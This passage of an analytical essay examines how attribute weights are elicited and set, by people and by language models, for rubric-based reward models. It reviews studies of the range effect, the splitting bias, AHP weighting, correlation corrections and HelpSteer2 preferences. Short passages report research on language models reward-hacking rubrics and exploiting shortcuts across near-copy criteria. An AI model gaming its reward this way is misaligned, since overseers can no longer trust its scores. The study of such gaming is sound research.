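| Direct rating | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Swing weighting | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Trade-off | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| SMART | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Analytic hierarchy process, balanced scale | 2.2 to 2.4 |
| Analytic hierarchy process, usual scale | 3.8 to 3.9 |

For 69% of people, all the methods ranked the same job first, so the choice of method often didn't matter. But a response that is 1 point ahead on the more important attribute and 2 points behind on the other loses when the weight ratio is 1.4 and wins when it is 3.8.

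The balanced scale has the same verbal labels as the usual one but lower numbers for most of them. "Strongly more important" means a ratio of 5 on the usual scale and 2.33 on the balanced one. People chose that label about equally often on both scales (22% and 18% of answers), so they apparently paid little attention to the numbers. In swing weighting, 62% of people used only multiples of ten.

Pöyhönen concludes that people mostly report the order of the attributes, using whatever numbers the method suggests. She gives the example of someone who weights four attributes as 10, 20, 40 and 70 with SMART, and as 70, 80, 90 and 100 with swing weighting. The order is the same, but the top attribute gets 7 times the weight of the bottom one with SMART and 1.4 times with swing weighting. She thinks this habit helps explain the range effect and the splitting bias, in which an objective gains weight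 when an analyst divides it into more attributes.

Fischer found a large gap between importance ratings and swing weights, while Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen found almost none. The results are compatible because Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen showed people the attributes' ranges with every method except some versions of the analytic hierarchy process, so their direct ratings weren't pure importance ratings. They also didn't vary the ranges. Hiding the ranges in the analytic hierarchy process made no difference, but those people had already seen them earlier in the experiment. The researchers say people may have either used or ignored the ranges throughout.

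The trade-off method did best on range sensitivity but was difficult to use. Of 373 people, 35 gave an answer that implied a weight of zero for one attribute, such as saying that the highest salary with the worst career prospects was no better than the worst of both. Only the 36 people who made all attributes equally important gave perfectly consistent trade-offs. Inconsistency rose with the number of attributes, nearly doubling between three and five. These people had no analyst to question them, and Pöyhönen recommends that analysts show people the results as they go and discuss any contradictions. Her small experiment suggests that learning about the method reduces the biases, though she calls it very preliminary.

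### Asking a language model for weights

Developers increasingly have language models set the weights, because a rubric written for a single prompt needs its own weights and experts are expensive. Several groups have used the analytic hierarchy process for this.

An early study, *AHP-Powered LLM Reasoning for Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Open-Ended Responses* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024), had ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge human answers to four open-ended questions, such as how to stop students cheating in exams. For each question, the model compared ten sample answers in pairs, gave reasons why one was better, and condensed about 225 reasons into ten criteria. It then compared all 80 answers in pairs on each criterion.

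The researchers took the model's ranking of the criteria and assumed that each criterion was 3 times as important as any lower one. They did not have the models compare the criteria in pairs, because the models tended to answer that two criteria were almost equally important. Since the model supplies only the order, with ten criteria the eigenvector gives the first criterion 22% of the weight and the last 3%, whatever the question is about.

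Range may affect this ranking indirectly. The model ranked the criteria by importance and by how often they came up as reasons, and a criterion on which the sample answers hardly differ will rarely be a reason to prefer one of them. GPT-4's scores agreed with the human ranking of the answers about cheating for 72.6% of pairs, compared with 61.6% when it compared whole answers without criteria. The two methods did equally well on another question about latecomers to meetings. The comparison changes the criteria and the weights together, so the weights may have contributed little to the gain.

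He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, had models compare criteria on that process's scale from 1 to 9. In one version, they replaced each ratio with a range of ratios that narrows as the model reports more confidence. They tested the method on 620 pairs of responses from JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions. A small judge was 69.8% accurate when it gave each response one overall score from 1 to 10, and 75.4% accurate with the version that uses ranges. The strongest judge reached 87.4% with overall scores and did worse with either version of the analytic hierarchy process. The overall scores use no separate criteria, and the right answer on JudgeBench depends on factual and logical correctness, so there is little to trade off between criteria.

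*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is a cleaner test because it changes only the weights and keeps the criteria and their pass-or-fail verdicts the same. To set the weights, GPT-4.1 sees the prompt and two criteria and picks the more important one, or neither. It does this twice, with the criteria in opposite orders, and the comparison counts only if the answers agree. The criterion picked as more important gets a fixed ratio over the other, and the weights come from the eigenvector. If the comparisons contradict each other too much, the model reviews them once.

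The table compares this method with equal weights, weights that GPT-4.1 stated all at once, and a method that ignores importance and only reduces the weight of criteria whose verdicts are correlated. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response scored higher.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Weights stated at once | Less weight for overlap | Pairwise importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
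| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 72.3 | 74.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 73.0 | 73.2 | 74.7 | 75.7 |

Asking for all the weights at once was barely better than not asking. Asking pairwise questions gained 2.6 points on average, but correcting only for overlap gained 1.7, so much of the problem with equal weights may be double counting. Yang and colleagues also chose the fixed ratio and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which probably inflates their method's results a little. The ratio doesn't seem to matter much, since every ratio they tried from 2 upwards beat the best alternative on average across four of the benchmarks.

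The ratio may have made little difference because the order of the criteria matters most, as Pöyhönen suspected of people's answers. The fixed ratio also limits how far the weights can spread. With a ratio of 3, no criterion can count more than 9 times as much as another, because every entry in the matrix lies between 1/3 and 3. A correct medicine dose could not count 50 times as much as a friendly closing line, even if the model rated it that much more important.

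Yang and colleagues also used the pairwise weights in reinforcement learning, where these weights generally did better than equal weights. For a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the length-adjusted win rate on a chat benchmark was 16.7% before training, 19.1% after training with equal weights and 23.5% after training with pairwise weights. GPT-4.1 both set the weights and judged the final responses, so part of that gain may reflect its own biases.

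GPT-4.1 sets the weights without considering the candidates' ranges, because its prompt includes an instruction not to guess what the candidate answers look like. This is mostly harmless for pass-or-fail criteria, because the two levels fix the range, as they do for the physicians' points in HealthBench. The prompt also defines importance as how much credit an answer should lose for failing a criterion, which amounts to asking for a swing weight.

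But a response that gets a dose wrong by 5% and one that gets it wrong by a factor of ten both fail the criterion. The right weight depends on which of these errors the candidates are likely to make, and GPT-4.1 has to set the weight without this information.

A developer could easily repeat Fischer's design with a language model. The developer would describe candidates whose correctness runs from 3.4 to 3.8 and ask for weights to apply on a local scale, then ask again after changing only the correctness range, to 0 to 4. If each point of correctness is worth the same across the whole range, the weight on correctness relative to brevity should rise tenfold. A model that gave the same weights both times would be giving importance ratings, even if the developer asked for swing weights.

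## Experiments on splitting an objective into finer attributes

If someone assigns 40% of the weight to general advice when scoring a medical response, the weights on its parts should still add up to 40% when an analyst lists them separately. In experiments, the total tends to grow with the number of parts. This matters for rubrics because they often split one objective into several criteria and leave another as a single criterion.

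### More detail, more weight

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight attributes in hierarchies with three objectives. The number of attributes varied from three to six, so some objectives had more detail than others. People gave significantly more weight to the more detailed objectives with several weighting techniques. The effect was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights from overall judgements instead of asking about each attribute. They think detailed objectives get more weight because the listed parts come to mind more easily.

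Warning people about the bias doesn't reliably prevent it. In *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008) tried instruction and training with local residents and university students who weighted objectives for regulating a lake and river. Most of the students avoided the bias, although some treated the task as a calculation exercise. Nearly all the residents increased an objective's total weight in proportion to its number of attributes.

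Average weights can hide how individuals respond to splitting an objective. In an example Pöyhönen reports, two objectives each got about half the weight on average. When one had two attributes and the other had four, the average weight of the more detailed objective rose to 0.64, close to the 0.67 it would get if all six attributes counted equally. But one person in that average gave the objective 0.77 before the split and 0.79 after.

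Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, argue that such averages can't support conclusions about individuals. Still, a change in the average means that some people changed their weights, though it doesn't show how many did or whether some moved in the opposite direction. The example comes from an experiment by Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen, who report in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) that splitting an attribute can either raise or lower its weight.

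### Starting from equal weights

Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, propose that people start by giving every attribute the same weight, then adjust towards their real preferences but stop too soon. A simple version of this idea for n attributes is:

stated weight = (1 − a) × 1/n + a × true weight

The number a measures how far the person adjusts, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Suppose a is 0.5 and someone's true weights are 0.6 for telling a patient to go to hospital and 0.4 for general advice. If she weights these two objectives directly, she gives the referral 0.55 and advice 0.45. If general advice is split into four attributes and she weights all five at once, she gives the referral 0.40 and the four advice attributes a total of 0.60.

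An analyst with both answers can solve for a and the true weight. According to the formula, the two weights on the referral differ by (1 − a) × (1/2 − 1/5). The actual difference is 0.15, so a is 0.5 and the true weight is 0.6.

Jacobi and Hobbs also collected two sets of weights per person, from employees of an electric utility who were considering ways to expand the power system. Each employee weighted all the attributes at once and also weighted them one branch of the hierarchy at a time. The results were consistent with the idea that people start from equal weights and adjust too little. But the accuracy of the corrected weights depends on the model, and it can't be checked directly because nobody can observe a person's true weights.

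The formula also can't explain why splitting sometimes lowers an objective's weight. If an analyst splits one objective and leaves the other whole, the split objective's starting share always goes up, so the formula predicts that its stated weight will go up too.

Both directions are possible if people mostly report the order of the attributes, as Pöyhönen concluded. Suppose a person gives 10 points to the least important attribute and 10 more for each step up the ranking:

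| True weights | Weight on advice as one attribute | Total weight on advice after the split |
|---|---|---|
| Referral 0.40, advice 0.60 (parts of 0.35 and 0.25) | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Referral 0.60, advice 0.40 (parts of 0.13, 0.11, 0.09 and 0.07) | 0.33 | 0.67 |

In the top row, advice as a whole ranks above the referral, but each part of advice ranks below the referral. Before the split, advice gets 20 points and the referral gets 10. After the split, the referral gets 30 and the two parts of advice get 20 and 10, so advice falls from 20 of 30 points to 30 of 60. In the bottom row, advice rises from 10 of 30 points to 100 of 150. This person ranks everything correctly each time, and the error comes from treating her ranks as amounts.

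### Whether people give nearly equal weights

Decision analysts call the tendency to give attributes similar weights equalising bias. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, tested for it with 146 university students who were choosing a mode of public transport. The bias was stronger with swing weighting, SMART and dividing points among the attributes than with the analytic hierarchy process or a method that compares the other attributes with the most and least important ones. Organising the attributes in a hierarchy reduced the bias with every method. However, more unequal weights aren't necessarily more accurate, and the usual scale of the analytic hierarchy process pushes weights apart regardless of people's actual preferences.

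Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, looked for these biases outside the laboratory. They collected 230 sets of weights from 61 environmental and energy decisions, such as how to manage a river or plan a power supply. Some sets came from individuals, and others were group averages. In the 96 sets used to test for equalising bias, the lowest weight on a main objective averaged 0.15 and the highest averaged 0.43. Only 5% of the sets had nearly equal weights.

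People in these decisions gave the objectives different weights, but they may have adjusted too little from equal weights. For example, someone whose true weights run from 0.05 to 0.60 could state weights from 0.15 to 0.43.

### Large and small branches in real decisions

Nearly all of the 61 cases for which the procedure is known used hierarchical weighting, in which people divide weight among the main objectives and then divide each objective's share among its attributes. Adding attributes to an objective doesn't automatically raise the objective's total weight, but it leaves a smaller share for each attribute.

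Marttunen, Belton and Lienert compared the largest and smallest branches in 103 sets of weights. In 71% of the sets, attributes in the smallest branch had a higher average weight than those in the largest. The researchers call this asymmetry bias and illustrate it with seven equally important attributes, two under one objective and five under another. The larger branch should get 2.5 times as much weight as the smaller one. If someone gives each branch half the weight, each attribute gets 0.25 in the smaller branch and only 0.10 in the larger one.

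But the 71% is weak evidence of an error, because each piece should be worth less when an analyst cuts an objective into smaller pieces. The two branches had roughly equal totals in 32% of the sets, which may mean that people ignored how much each branch contained, or that the objectives mattered about equally. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't check whether the weights matched people's real preferences. They also chose the cases to cover a range of hierarchy sizes, and half of the cases had only one set of weights.

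The researchers have stronger evidence about long lists of attributes. The largest weight on any attribute averaged 0.40 in hierarchies with at most five attributes and 0.18 in those with more than 15. In three cases, the five to eight least important attributes together weighed as much as the most important one. The researchers suggest considering a simpler hierarchy when there are more than 15 attributes.

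### Equal points in a rubric

None of these experiments concerned language model outputs. We don't know whether physicians or annotators who write rubrics show the same bias, but a developer could test this by asking half of them to weight general advice as one criterion and the other half to weight the same advice split into four.

When every criterion is worth the same number of points, an attribute's weight depends on how many criteria it has, even if nobody has a bias. Suppose a rubric for chest pain has one criterion on emergency referral and four on general advice, each worth 1 point. The referral is then 20% of the reward. A response that sends the user to hospital and meets one advice criterion scores 0.4, while one that never mentions a hospital but meets all four advice criteria scores 0.8.

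For the referral to be half of the reward, the developer must give it 4 points. The response with the referral then scores 0.63 and the other scores 0.50. But if someone later adds four more advice criteria at 1 point each, the referral's share drops to a third. The developer can prevent this by first dividing the reward among objectives, then dividing each objective's share among its criteria.

Some objectives are also easier to break into criteria than others. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies 12,956 criteria from rubrics for 500 prompts. Criteria that reward a response for including certain content carry 90.2% of the weight, and those that check for errors or forbidden content carry 8.6%. The paper explains that a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should include but not every way it might mislead. During training, the share of content criteria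 that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error and forbidden-content criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

### Biased weights and double counting

One reason a rubric can give general advice too much weight is that the person who set the points misjudged how much several separate benefits are worth together. For example, a rubric might have one criterion each for rest, fluids, diet and follow-up, and their points might add up to too much. The remedy is to ask her how much the four should be worth in total.

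If the four criteria are "clear", "well organised", "easy to follow" and "uses plain language", they mostly measure the same quality. Each weight could be sensible on its own, but a confusing response would lose most of the points on all four for the same fault. Asking for more careful weights for each criterion separately won't fix this double counting. The developer has to merge the criteria, reduce their weights, or award the points only if a response meets them all.

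*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes treating a criterion as redundant if removing it would change only how many points each quality gets, not which qualities the rubric evaluates. The guide doesn't count prerequisites as redundant, so a rubric can check both that code compiles and that it passes its tests. Code that doesn't compile fails both criteria, but the developer may well want it to score lower than code that runs and gives a wrong answer.

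Rubrics written by language models can fail this test badly. *ARCO* (2026), a paper on multi-step agents, shows one generated rubric with seven identical criteria and another with seven differently worded criteria on a single theme. *CDRRM* (2026) removes one to three criteria at random from each training example, retrains the reward model, and concludes that a significant portion of the criteria are redundant.

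Removing all similar criteria also has a drawback. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has language models write criteria from the viewpoints of different roles and deletes only exact duplicates, because a criterion probably matters if several roles suggest it independently. This reasoning would be more convincing if different people filled the roles, since one language model may suggest the same obvious criterion in every role. Even with people, the number who suggest a criterion may not reflect its importance. For example, everyone might mention clear writing while only one physician mentions a rare drug interaction.

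### Corrections for correlated criteria

In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) split rubric criteria into finer ones and then correct the weights. A language model writes a rubric after seeing eight sample responses. It splits any criterion that more than two of the responses meet, because such a criterion does little to distinguish between them. It also removes criteria that substantially overlap with others. On JudgeBench, this increased the average number of criteria per rubric from 7.4 to about 20.

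The researchers then compared three ways to weight the criteria. Each figure is the percentage of pairs in which the judge picked the correct or preferred response. PPE is a set of about 10,200 human choices between chatbot responses.

| Judge and benchmark | Equal weights | Weights from a language model | Weights corrected for correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 70.0 | 72.4 | 73.3 |
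| GPT-4o, PPE | 71.2 | 72.6 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | 61.1 | 63.5 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, PPE | 68.2 | 69.7 | 70.9 |

The correction beat equal weights by 2.5 to 3.7 points, even though the rubrics had already been filtered for overlap. Its lead over the language model's weights was only about 1 point. On the 350 JudgeBench pairs used here, that is a difference of three or four pairs, so the lead there is more likely to be chance than the lead on PPE.

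The correction multiplies a list of equal weights by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances of the criterion scores. Suppose the scores on the five chest pain criteria all have a variance of 1, the four advice criteria have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, and none is correlated with the referral. The referral then keeps a weight of 1 and each advice criterion gets 1/√(1 + 3 × 0.8), or 0.54. This raises the referral's share of the total weight from 20% to 32%. As the correlation among the advice criteria approaches 1, the share rises only to 33%, so four nearly identical criteria together still count twice as much as one. Removing near-copies before applying the correction therefore makes sense.

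Shen and colleagues justify the correction by treating each criterion as a noisy vote on which response is better. When two votes tend to be wrong in the same cases, the second adds little information. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) make a similar assumption in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, where they use the pattern of met criteria as evidence about a single underlying quality instead of adding up points.

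In multi-attribute utility theory, a correlation between attributes doesn't affect their weights. Suppose responses that give the right dose nearly always include the right allergy warning. The two criteria are highly correlated, but a patient needs both, and a response with only one could do harm. The correction would reduce the weight on both. The lower weights may help a developer who only wants to predict which response people will pick, but they are riskier in a training reward, because training can produce responses that meet only one criterion.

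Near-copies of a criterion also cause a problem in training, because a language model that learns a shortcut for satisfying one of them scores well on all of them. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the model can't rely on any single criterion. If each of four near-copies has an independent 50% chance of being left out, all four are absent in only 6% of steps. Dropping them as a block raises this to 50%, and the researchers report that it improved scores from a stronger judge not used in training. But block dropout doesn't remove the double counting, since the four copies still count four times in every step that includes them.

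## Rating data on whether fixed weights predict overall preferences

A developer may not need accurate weights if a weighted sum with inaccurate weights still picks the right response. Psychologists who compared formulas with human experts in the 1970s found good reasons to expect this to happen often.

### Simple sums against expert judgement

A linear model predicts an outcome by adding up weighted scores. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) calls such a model proper if its weights come from a method that optimises the predictions, such as regression, and improper if they don't. He summarises earlier research that found proper models beat clinical intuition at predicting one number, such as a graduate student's grades, from others.

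Improper models also did well. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, a working paper, reviews various situations in which weights with the right sign but a random size predicted better than human judges, and better than regression models fitted to the judges' predictions. In 1974, Dawes and Corrigan found that equal weights did better still.

In one of Dawes's examples, a model predicts whether a couple is happy by comparing how often they have sex with how often they fight. He summed up the result as "if we love more than we hate, we are happy". Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, suggests that such models work partly because somebody used expertise to choose the variables. An irrelevant variable, such as average rainfall in Nigeria, would not have predicted a couple's happiness at any weight. Similarly, a developer's most important choice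 is which attributes to score, such as correctness and harmlessness, and that choice comes before any weights are set.

The results apply only to variables with a fixed direction, which some attributes of responses lack. The researchers coded every variable so that higher values pointed towards the same outcome, and they ignored interactions that could reverse this. More verbosity can make a response better or worse, and more helpfulness makes a response worse when the user asks how to make a nerve agent.

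The comparison with experts also doesn't apply to reward models. An admissions officer can be wrong about a student's future grades, so a formula can predict them more accurately than she does. But if a reward model is supposed to match an annotator's overall preferences, a formula can improve on her own reports only by smoothing out her inconsistencies.

A simulation study, *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* (1998), is much less favourable to equal weights. It simulates people whose stated weights are right on average but contain random errors. Weights from ratio judgements and from rank orders both led to substantially better decisions than equal weights in every case. Ratio judgements led to better decisions than rank orders when the errors were small or moderate, and to equally good ones when the errors were large.

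The better of two rank-based methods gives three attributes weights of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, so a developer who trusts only the order of the attributes can still do better than weighting them equally. However, the simulation leaves out systematic errors such as the splitting bias. It also measures decisions against a person's true weights, while Dawes predicted uncertain outcomes, where even the best weights leave large errors.

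### When the weights hardly matter

Whether a change of weights matters depends mostly on how the attributes correlate. Take two attributes, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and call their correlation ρ. One developer gives both a weight of 0.5, and another gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The correlation between the two developers' totals is:

√((0.5 + 0.5ρ) / (0.68 + 0.32ρ))

If the scores are normally distributed, one can also calculate how often the developers disagree about which of two randomly chosen responses is better.

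| Correlation between the attributes | Correlation between the totals | Pairs ranked differently |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 6% |
| 0 | 0.86 | 17% |
| −0.8 | 0.49 | 34% |

With a correlation of 0.943, as between helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2, the developers would disagree on only 3% of pairs.

The bottom row is closer to the request about someone else's locked phone, where the most helpful responses are the most harmful. The two attributes also conflict more among good candidates than among random ones. If a developer drops every response that another one dominates, then for any two that remain, each is better than the other on one attribute, unless their scores are identical. A better language model writes fewer responses that are bad on every attribute, so it may need more accurate weights than a poor one.

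### One overall rating against five attributes

NVIDIA later released overall preferences from the same annotation tasks as the HelpSteer2 ratings discussed earlier. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) uses both to compare reward models trained on ratings with those trained on choices. Each annotator rated two responses on the five attributes, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. After filtering, 7,118 pairs remained.

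The researchers trained every reward model from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. For one version of Bradley-Terry training, they multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference, so a mistake about a "much better" response counted three times as much as the same mistake about a "slightly better" one. The RewardBench scores below date from 2024.

| Training method | RewardBench score |
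|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes, then a weighted sum | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, without preference strength | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, with loss multiplied by preference strength | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then Bradley-Terry with strength | 93.7 |

Using all five attributes did slightly worse than using helpfulness alone, even though the researchers had searched for the best five weights on RewardBench itself, trying values from −1 to 1 for each in steps of 0.1. They also used RewardBench to choose which saved version of each model to report, so gaps of less than a point between the methods are weak evidence that one is better. Using all five attributes scored higher in one category, difficult chat, by 85.5 to 84.2.

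Helpfulness is already an overall quality rating, so a developer who has it apparently gains little from adding the other four ratings. Testing how well those four predict the overall preference without helpfulness would be more informative, because a weighted sum is most useful when no reliable overall rating exists.

The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the overall preference. But when the ratings were equal, annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs, so their choices contained distinctions that the five-level scale had missed. This may explain why the combined method scored highest. When Wang and colleagues instead trained on choices derived from the old ratings, the score was 92.9, no better than regression on helpfulness.

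The researchers used a language model to measure how often annotators discussed the other attributes in their written justifications. Helpfulness appeared in 77.5% of justifications, correctness in 61.4%, coherence in 30.3%, verbosity in 23.6% and complexity in 8.0%. These shares can't serve as weights. Coherence scores, for example, averaged 3.64 out of 4, so annotators often had no difference in coherence to mention, but a large difference might still have mattered a lot to them.

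The annotators also had guidelines for making trade-offs, which were to favour instruction-following first, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. If annotators scored each of the four from 0 to 4 and applied this order strictly, fixed weights of 125, 25, 5 and 1 would reproduce every choice. A weighted sum that predicted these preferences well might therefore show only that the annotators had followed the guidelines.

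### Training attribute scores and overall scores together

Developers can train a reward model on both ratings and overall preferences. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one language model to output an overall score and several attribute scores. They train the overall score on choices between responses, using the Bradley-Terry loss, and the attribute scores on ratings, using squared error. They add the two losses, so both kinds of data shape the internal representation that all the scores share. The ratings and the choices can come from different prompts.

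Their first theorem says that a high overall score guarantees a certain average attribute score:

average attribute score ≥ c × overall score − ε

The constants c and ε are at least zero. If c is 0.2 and ε is 1, an overall score of 10 would guarantee an average of at least 1, and an overall score of 5 would guarantee an average of at least 0. If c is zero, a higher overall score would not raise the guaranteed average.

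The theorem assumes that the equally weighted sum of the attribute scores doesn't, on balance, fall as the overall score rises. Zhang and colleagues consider this natural because people usually choose responses that are better on the attributes taken together. That is plausible for correctness and coherence. However, the assumption concerns only the sum, so harmlessness could fall if helpfulness rose enough to compensate. Because the theorem assumes that an equally weighted sum roughly agrees with people's preferences, it also can't be evidence for that agreement.

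The experiments show how much the quality of the attribute scores matters. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for a plain average of those scores, with and without joint training. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Language model and attribute ratings | Trained on ratings only | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters, UltraFeedback | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters, HelpSteer2 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
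| Mistral, 7 billion parameters, UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters, HelpSteer2 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

The weights are equal in both columns, so the gains of 4 to 14 points come entirely from changes in the scores. With HelpSteer2, equal weights even reward verbosity, which NVIDIA's weights penalise. A developer with a small reward model should probably improve its attribute scores before adjusting the weights.

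But we can't tell from these figures whether the correctness score became a better measure of correctness. The attribute scores are all computed from a shared representation, so information about the overall preference may have leaked into each of them. That would make their average more accurate on RewardBench but the separate scores less useful for explaining why a response did well.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the reward models on prompts from a different source than the models' training data. They used each model to train a small Gemma model and to pick the best of up to 405 responses, then measured quality with a larger reward model trained on data from the new source. A simpler combination, which added the outputs of separately trained overall and attribute models, improved steadily, while two earlier remedies for reward hacking had mixed results. But it picked worse responses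 than the overall model alone, which the researchers attribute to the weakness of the attribute model.

The jointly trained model did best in both tests. Its overall score worked about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute scores, so the ratings seem to have helped by improving the shared representation. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, ordinary reward models no longer showed clear reward hacking on the new prompts, but the joint model still did better. These tests used a reward model as the judge, so the results still need to be checked with human judges.

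### Weights based on the spread of ratings

*ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculates the weights from how the ratings are distributed, without anyone stating how important each attribute is. The attributes are ten safety rules, such as preventing discrimination, that the researchers selected from a list of 100 with the help of GPT-4. A Llama 3 model rated the responses in about 70,000 pairs on every rule. People had picked the better response in each pair.

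Li and colleagues calculated the entropy of each rule's ratings, which is low when most responses get the same rating and high when the ratings spread evenly over the scale. With p as the share of responses at each rating level, it is:

H = −Σ p log p

Rules whose ratings had higher entropy were worse at predicting people's choices. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another. The researchers therefore make each rule's weight proportional to e^(−H/2), where H is the entropy of its ratings. If 90% of responses get the top rating on one rule and 10% get the bottom one, while ratings on another rule are spread evenly over five levels, the entropies are 0.33 and 1.61, and the first rule gets 1.9 times the weight of the second.

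The entropy weights scored 88.5% on the safety tasks in RewardBench, compared with 85.5% for equal weights, 84.2% for random weights and 86.0% for a small network that varies the weights with the prompt. Most of the gain over equal weights came from Do Not Answer, one of the five groups of tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different starting model, equal weights got 77.7%, random weights 80.6% and the entropy weights 83.1%, so equal weights are evidently not always a safe default.

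The link between entropy and accuracy can't hold for every rule. If all preferred responses score 1 on a rule and all rejected ones score 0, the rule is perfectly accurate, but its entropy is 0.69, the highest possible with two levels. If every response scores 1, the rule has zero entropy and gets the largest weight, although it can't distinguish better responses from worse ones. Li and colleagues prove that training would leave a rule's weight near zero if better responses don't score higher on it. They call such rules maximally entropic, but a rule with evenly spread ratings can still be informative.

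The method may still work for many rules, because a language model's ratings may be scattered when a rule is hard for it to apply. In that case, the weights measure how reliably the model can judge each rule, not how much people care about it. If a privacy rule matters a lot but the model applies it badly, the rule will get a low weight. A clearer rule or a better judge would be a better remedy.

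### Why accurate predictions are weak evidence

A weighted sum can predict almost all of a person's choices even if it is the wrong formula for her preferences. The annotator from the gamble test had the utility function 0.3u₁ + 0.4u₂ + 0.3u₁u₂ for helpfulness and harmlessness. If each attribute can be 0, 2 or 4, there are nine kinds of response and 36 pairs. A sum with weights of 0.43 and 0.57 predicts her choice in 35 of those pairs, or 97%.

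The only mistake is that the sum ranks the flat refusal above the general account of how phone locks fail. A developer might accept that error rate, but training on the sum will favour refusals over general accounts whenever the choice comes up.

Researchers could test fixed weights more directly by predicting choices from the differences in attribute ratings, then adding an interaction term such as helpfulness × harmlessness. If the term improved predictions on new pairs, the trade-off between the attributes would depend on their levels. Neither *HelpSteer2-Preference* nor *ENCORE* includes this test. HelpSteer2's ratings and preferences are public, but its attributes don't include harmlessness, so researchers could use it to test only other interactions, such as correctness × verbosity.

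Such a test would also have to account for halo effects, in which a rater's overall impression influences her ratings of the separate attributes. Suppose two attributes are uncorrelated and an annotator's overall preference gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If she rates each attribute accurately, an equally weighted sum of her ratings has a correlation of 0.86 with her overall preference. If she adds her overall impression to both ratings, that correlation rises to 0.97, and the two ratings correlate with each other at 0.64.

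The equal weights are still just as wrong, but the ratings already reflect the correct weights. This could easily happen in HelpSteer2, because the same people rated the attributes and then stated a preference in the same task. Having one group rate the attributes and another state preferences would reduce the problem.

High correlations between attributes make it hard to estimate their weights, even without a halo effect. When two ratings have a correlation of 0.943, the standard error of each one's regression weight is three times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. This hardly affects predictions for responses similar to those rated, but it matters if training produces responses that are correct but unhelpful, or helpful but incorrect.

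Some attributes also vary too little in the data. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Probing Preference Representations* that 42% of the helpfulness ratings in the original HelpSteer dataset are at the top level, so the ratings can't be used to tell which of two such responses is better. They also trained simple classifiers to read attributes from the internal representations of existing reward models. For one small Gemma reward model, the classifier distinguished harmful from harmless responses only 54.5% of the time, compared with 74.5% for correct and incorrect ones. This may be because the responses in its training pairs seldom differed in harmfulness.

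Another problem is that many benchmark pairs contain one response that is plainly better. If one response is better on every attribute in 90% of pairs, any positive weights rank those pairs correctly, and weights that do no better than chance on the other 10% still reach 95% accuracy. RewardBench's ordinary chat category compares good responses with bad ones, and every model that Wang and colleagues trained on ratings or with the Bradley-Terry loss scored at least 95% on it.

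The difficult chat category compares good responses with great ones, but GPT-4 labelled the better response in some of its pairs. On those pairs, the best model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* scored 11 to 19 points below another model whose training data probably included GPT-4's judgements. On pairs labelled by people, the two models scored within about 2 points of each other. A developer who tunes weights on the whole category may be fitting them to GPT-4's trade-offs.

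Wang and colleagues excluded from the training data the 22% of pairs in which annotators' preferences averaged roughly zero, for example because two slightly preferred one response and the third slightly preferred the other. Like the filtering of the HelpSteer2 ratings, this may have hidden real differences in how people weigh the attributes. A fairer test of fixed weights would keep such pairs and report accuracy separately for the ones where each response is better on at least one attribute.

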